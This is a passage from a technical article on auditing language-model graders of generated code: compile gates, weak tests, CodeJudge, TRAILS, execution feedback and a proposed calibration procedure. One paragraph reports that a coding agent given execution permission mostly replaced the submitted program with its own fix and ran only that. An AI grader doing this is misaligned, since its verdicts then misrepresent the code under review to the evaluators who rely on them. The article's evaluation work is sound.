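| Opening bracket removed | 12% | 76% | 100% |
| Undeclared variable added | 15% | 85% | 100% |
| Replaced with unrelated code | 80% | 97% | 100% |
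| Last bracketed block removed | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| None (valid file) | 12% | 8% | 21% |

When the model only read the code, it rejected files with a missing bracket no more often than valid files. Adding compiler output to the prompt helped considerably, but the model still accepted 35 of the 146 files with a missing bracket. A hard gate, which automatically rejects any file that fails to compile, caught all 146. Ordinary code, rather than a model, should enforce rules that have no exceptions.

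The gate did little to catch files missing their last block. The pipeline rejected them about as often as it rejected valid files, evidently because many still compiled and ran. A program cut off between two complete blocks may still be well formed but do less than it should.

Unrelated code can also pass. In a companion experiment with OpenMP, a similar system, the model rejected only two of 51 unrelated programs when it read the code alone. The full pipeline rejected 14 of 20. The other six compiled, ran and passed the model's review, although they contained no OpenMP code.

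### When a gate rejects useful code

Gates can also reject valid code. In the OpenACC experiment, the model accepted 115 unmodified, hand-written files that failed to compile or stopped with an error. Sollenberger and colleagues don't explain these failures, but unsupported compiler features or a problem with the machine could have caused them.

The most common difficulty is that code fragments often can't run on their own. Even the correct answer `[x for sub in lst for x in sub]` raises an error, because `lst` is undefined. The four lines in ICE-Score's usage example end in a `return` that is valid only inside a function. A snippet can also depend on an import or a helper function elsewhere in the project.

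The pipeline should therefore add the surrounding code a fragment needs before checking it. That means defining `lst` first for the flattening task and placing the lines ending in `return` inside a function. If the task description doesn't specify what the surrounding code provides, the pipeline should report "could not check" rather than "failed", so that someone can tell a missing environment from a faulty program.

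A failed gate should set the functional correctness score to the minimum, but it shouldn't determine the usefulness score. `print(max(xs)` fails the first check but needs only a closing parenthesis to be a solution. If the pipeline adds it, it should record the change and run the tests again, because many programs with one trivial error have other faults.

### When tests pass code that does nothing

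Tests can also give undeserved credit. In CoderEval, an empty function or a bare return statement passed the tests for 26 Java tasks, and `return None` passed for one Python task. The benchmark's own reference solutions failed the tests for another 20 Java tasks and 39 Python tasks. Crupi and colleagues removed all of these tasks, which left 184 in Java and 190 in Python.

A test suite may also never run. In the MBPP release that Farrag audited, 252 programs labeled buggy passed only because they loaded without an error. None of them passed once Farrag ran the tests properly. Submitting a stub would have revealed the problem.

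EvalPlus addresses weak tests by adding more to existing benchmarks. It starts from hand-written tests and generates many more inputs by using a language model and altering existing inputs. In Farrag's audit, 12 of 164 HumanEval programs labeled buggy passed the original tests, but only five passed the extended ones. The extra tests also exposed faults in some of the benchmark's supposedly correct solutions.

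Weak tests remain a problem on harder tasks. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a large set of programming problems, are wrong, and that 46% of the programs that pass in CodeContests are too slow. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) adds that test suites designed around language models' errors can miss the kinds of errors people make.

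Tests written by a language model also need checking. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites research that often found 34% to 62% of generated unit tests to be invalid. If the model looks at faulty code while writing a test, it may use the code's actual output as the expected one, and the faulty code then passes the test. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 papers, recommends checking expected outputs against the specification and running the tests on programs with known faults.

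### Having the model analyze before it decides

When nobody can run the code, the remaining option is to improve how the model reads it. CodeJudge's analyze-then-summarize method uses two prompts. In response to the first, the model lists what the task requires, examines the code's logic and reports any requirement the code doesn't meet. The second prompt includes that report, and the model uses it to give a verdict.

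Tong and Zhang tested the method with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. The table shows the average accuracy over five languages.

| Method | With a reference solution | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CodeJudge | 80.56% | 73.13% |
| Plain request for "Yes" or "No" | 75.96% | 65.15% |
| ICE-Score (only a 4 counts as "correct") | 70.91% | 62.47% |

CodeJudge did best, but simply asking the model whether the code was correct also beat ICE-Score, so some of CodeJudge's lead over ICE-Score comes from asking for a verdict instead of a score. With Llama-3-70B and a reference solution, CodeJudge's accuracy averaged about 84%, compared with 78% for the simple question. On competition problems from APPS, CodeJudge's accuracy with GPT-3.5 fell to 68.33% with a reference solution and 57.00% without one.

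These results are from 2024, and current models make far fewer errors on short programs even with a plain prompt. The order of analysis and verdict still matters for some newer models, as Mahmud found with circuit designs. But a better analysis doesn't guarantee that the model will detect a missing bracket.

### Showing the grader what happened when the code ran

Farrag tested whether six current models judge programs better when they can see execution results. Many task descriptions include an example or two, such as a call and the value it should return. Farrag ran each program on these examples and added the results to the prompt, showing the value returned, the value expected and whether they matched. The models then gave a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

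| Kind of error | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection, audited labels | −1.5 | −2.7 to −0.4 |
| False rejection, corrected labels | −0.4 | −1.4 to 0.5 |
| False acceptance, audited labels | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.1 |

Both kinds of error became slightly less common on the audited labels. In judgments of correct programs, the results turned 96 rejections into acceptances but also turned 57 acceptances into rejections. After Farrag corrected the labels for further defects, the effect on false rejections was too small to distinguish from zero.

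The models already accepted only about 1% of buggy programs, so there was little room for improvement. All the programs compiled, so the experiment didn't test whether execution results help a grader recognize code that can't run. The older DeepSeek model improved much more when it saw compiler errors. Also, programmers are most likely to have handled the examples in the task description, so a faulty program may well pass them.

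Stronger evidence, such as test results, doesn't always change a model's judgment. Farrag cites one study in which five of six reviewing models rejected fewer acceptable patches when given official test results. In another, telling two models that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

A grader that can run code may still not run the code that was submitted. Farrag gave a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra permission to execute programs during 300 reviews. It issued commands in 171 of them, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the original program unchanged only once. A pipeline that needs evidence about the submitted code should itself run that code and save the result.

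### Combining tests with judgment

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* (2026) found that writing tests and predicting correctness directly both become unreliable on harder problems. A method that combined them consistently outperformed either one alone. The generated tests were also more accurate and more varied when the model wrote them in sequence rather than independently.

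Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, divide the work differently. In their method, TRAILS:

1. A model reads the task and generates inputs for several different situations.
2. The pipeline runs the submitted code on those inputs and records the outputs.
3. A model sees the task, an input and its output, but not the code, and decides whether the output is right.
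4. The score is the share of outputs judged right, and code above a chosen threshold counts as correct.

For `[x for x in lst]`, the model would receive the input `[[1, 2], [3]]` and an identical output. It only has to detect that the output is still nested, and the familiar look of the code can't mislead it. The model also doesn't have to write the exact expected output, which is harder than checking one.

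In tests on contest problems with three mid-sized open models, TRAILS improved the Matthews correlation by up to 39% compared with having the same model reason about the code step by step. The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance.

However, TRAILS can miss code that crashes only on valid edge cases. When code crashes on an input, TRAILS treats the input as possibly invalid, tries to repair it, and discards it if the repair fails. It eventually rejects code that crashes on every input, but it can discard the valid inputs that would reveal a narrower bug. A grader meant to catch non-running code should keep those crashes and check whether the task allows the inputs that caused them.

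A language model can also catch faults that execution misses. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) translated scientific programs between parallel programming systems. Their automatic check accepted a translation if it compiled, exited normally and didn't print a failure message. A language model later reviewed translations that had passed this check and found faulty ones. A program that does nothing can pass such a check, for example, so a reader has to notice that the computation is missing.

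Running a grader's proposed fix can reduce false rejections. A filter that Farrag tested runs both the submitted program and the model's fix. It reverses the rejection if the two behave identically on the generated inputs, or if the fix fails where the original works. This lowered false rejections of Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, but false acceptances rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

A language-model grader may be a reasonable substitute for tests when choosing training data. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that selecting solutions with a language model worked about as well as using structured test suites, and better than using minimal checks. It also found signs that the two methods pick up different strengths, which is a reason to combine them.

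### A proposed audit

The following proposed procedure combines the studies' methods to check whether a particular grader gives undeserved credit. None of the studies tested it as a whole. It needs about 100 tasks with trustworthy tests, ideally tasks similar to those the grader will score.

For each task, prepare these six answers:

| Answer | How to make it | Expected correctness (0 to 4) | Expected usefulness (0 to 4) |
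|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Keep the function's name and arguments, with only `pass` inside | 0 | 0, or 1 at most |
| Truncated | Cut a correct solution off halfway | Usually 0 | Depends on what remains |
| Irrelevant | Take a correct solution to another task and give it the requested function name | Usually 0 | 0, or 1 at most |
| Malformed | Remove one bracket from a correct solution | 0 | 3 |
| Real failure | Use a failed attempt by a model under evaluation | Below 4 | Depends on the repair needed |
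| Correct | Use a working solution that differs from any reference in the prompt | 4 | 4 |

Renaming the irrelevant function makes the test harder, because models often infer a program's purpose from its names. Real failures are needed because graders catch planted bugs more easily than real ones. Correct answers help detect a grader that passes the other tests by rejecting everything, as some models did when their prompt banned partial credit.

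Then:

1. **Run every answer through the tests.** If a stub passes, fix the tests or drop the task. If a truncated or irrelevant answer happens to work, replace it.
2. **Grade the answers in random order.** Use the real prompt and score parser, and don't tell the model which group an answer belongs to. Record unreadable replies as missing.
3. **Calculate each group's mean score and the share above the pass mark.** A single average over all the groups would hide the problem. With 100 stubs and no acceptances, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3%.
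4. **Add the gates and repeat.** The difference shows how much undeserved credit parsing, running and testing remove, and how many correct answers they wrongly block.

The next step is to calibrate the grader on a random sample of ordinary submissions that have also been through the tests. This means calculating the share of submissions at each score that pass. If only half of the submissions scoring 3 pass, a 3 is weak evidence that code works.

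For a grader that only accepts or rejects, the sample gives a false acceptance rate *f* and a false rejection rate *r*. If the grader accepts a share *a* of all submissions, the estimated share that really works is

(*a* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *r*).

The grader in the first section had a false acceptance rate of 25% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and it accepted 64 of 100 snippets. The formula gives (0.64 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.10) = 0.60, which matches the 60 snippets that were correct. The formula only works if the error rates also hold for the new submissions. Each model in a comparison needs its own tested sample, because graders can be more generous to one model's failures than to another's, as Faros AI found.

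Tests can't calibrate the usefulness scores. To check those, at least two programmers should rate a smaller sample on the 0 to 4 scale and compare the grader's disagreement with them to their disagreement with each other. Fine-tuning on such ratings is possible, but it needs far more of them than an audit does.

The final report should list correctness and usefulness in separate columns, with the number of answers that failed each gate and the number that the pipeline couldn't check. An answer with a missing bracket would then score 0 for correctness and 3 for usefulness, instead of a single 2 that could reflect either one. Evaluators should repeat the audit whenever the model, prompt, rubric or score parser changes.
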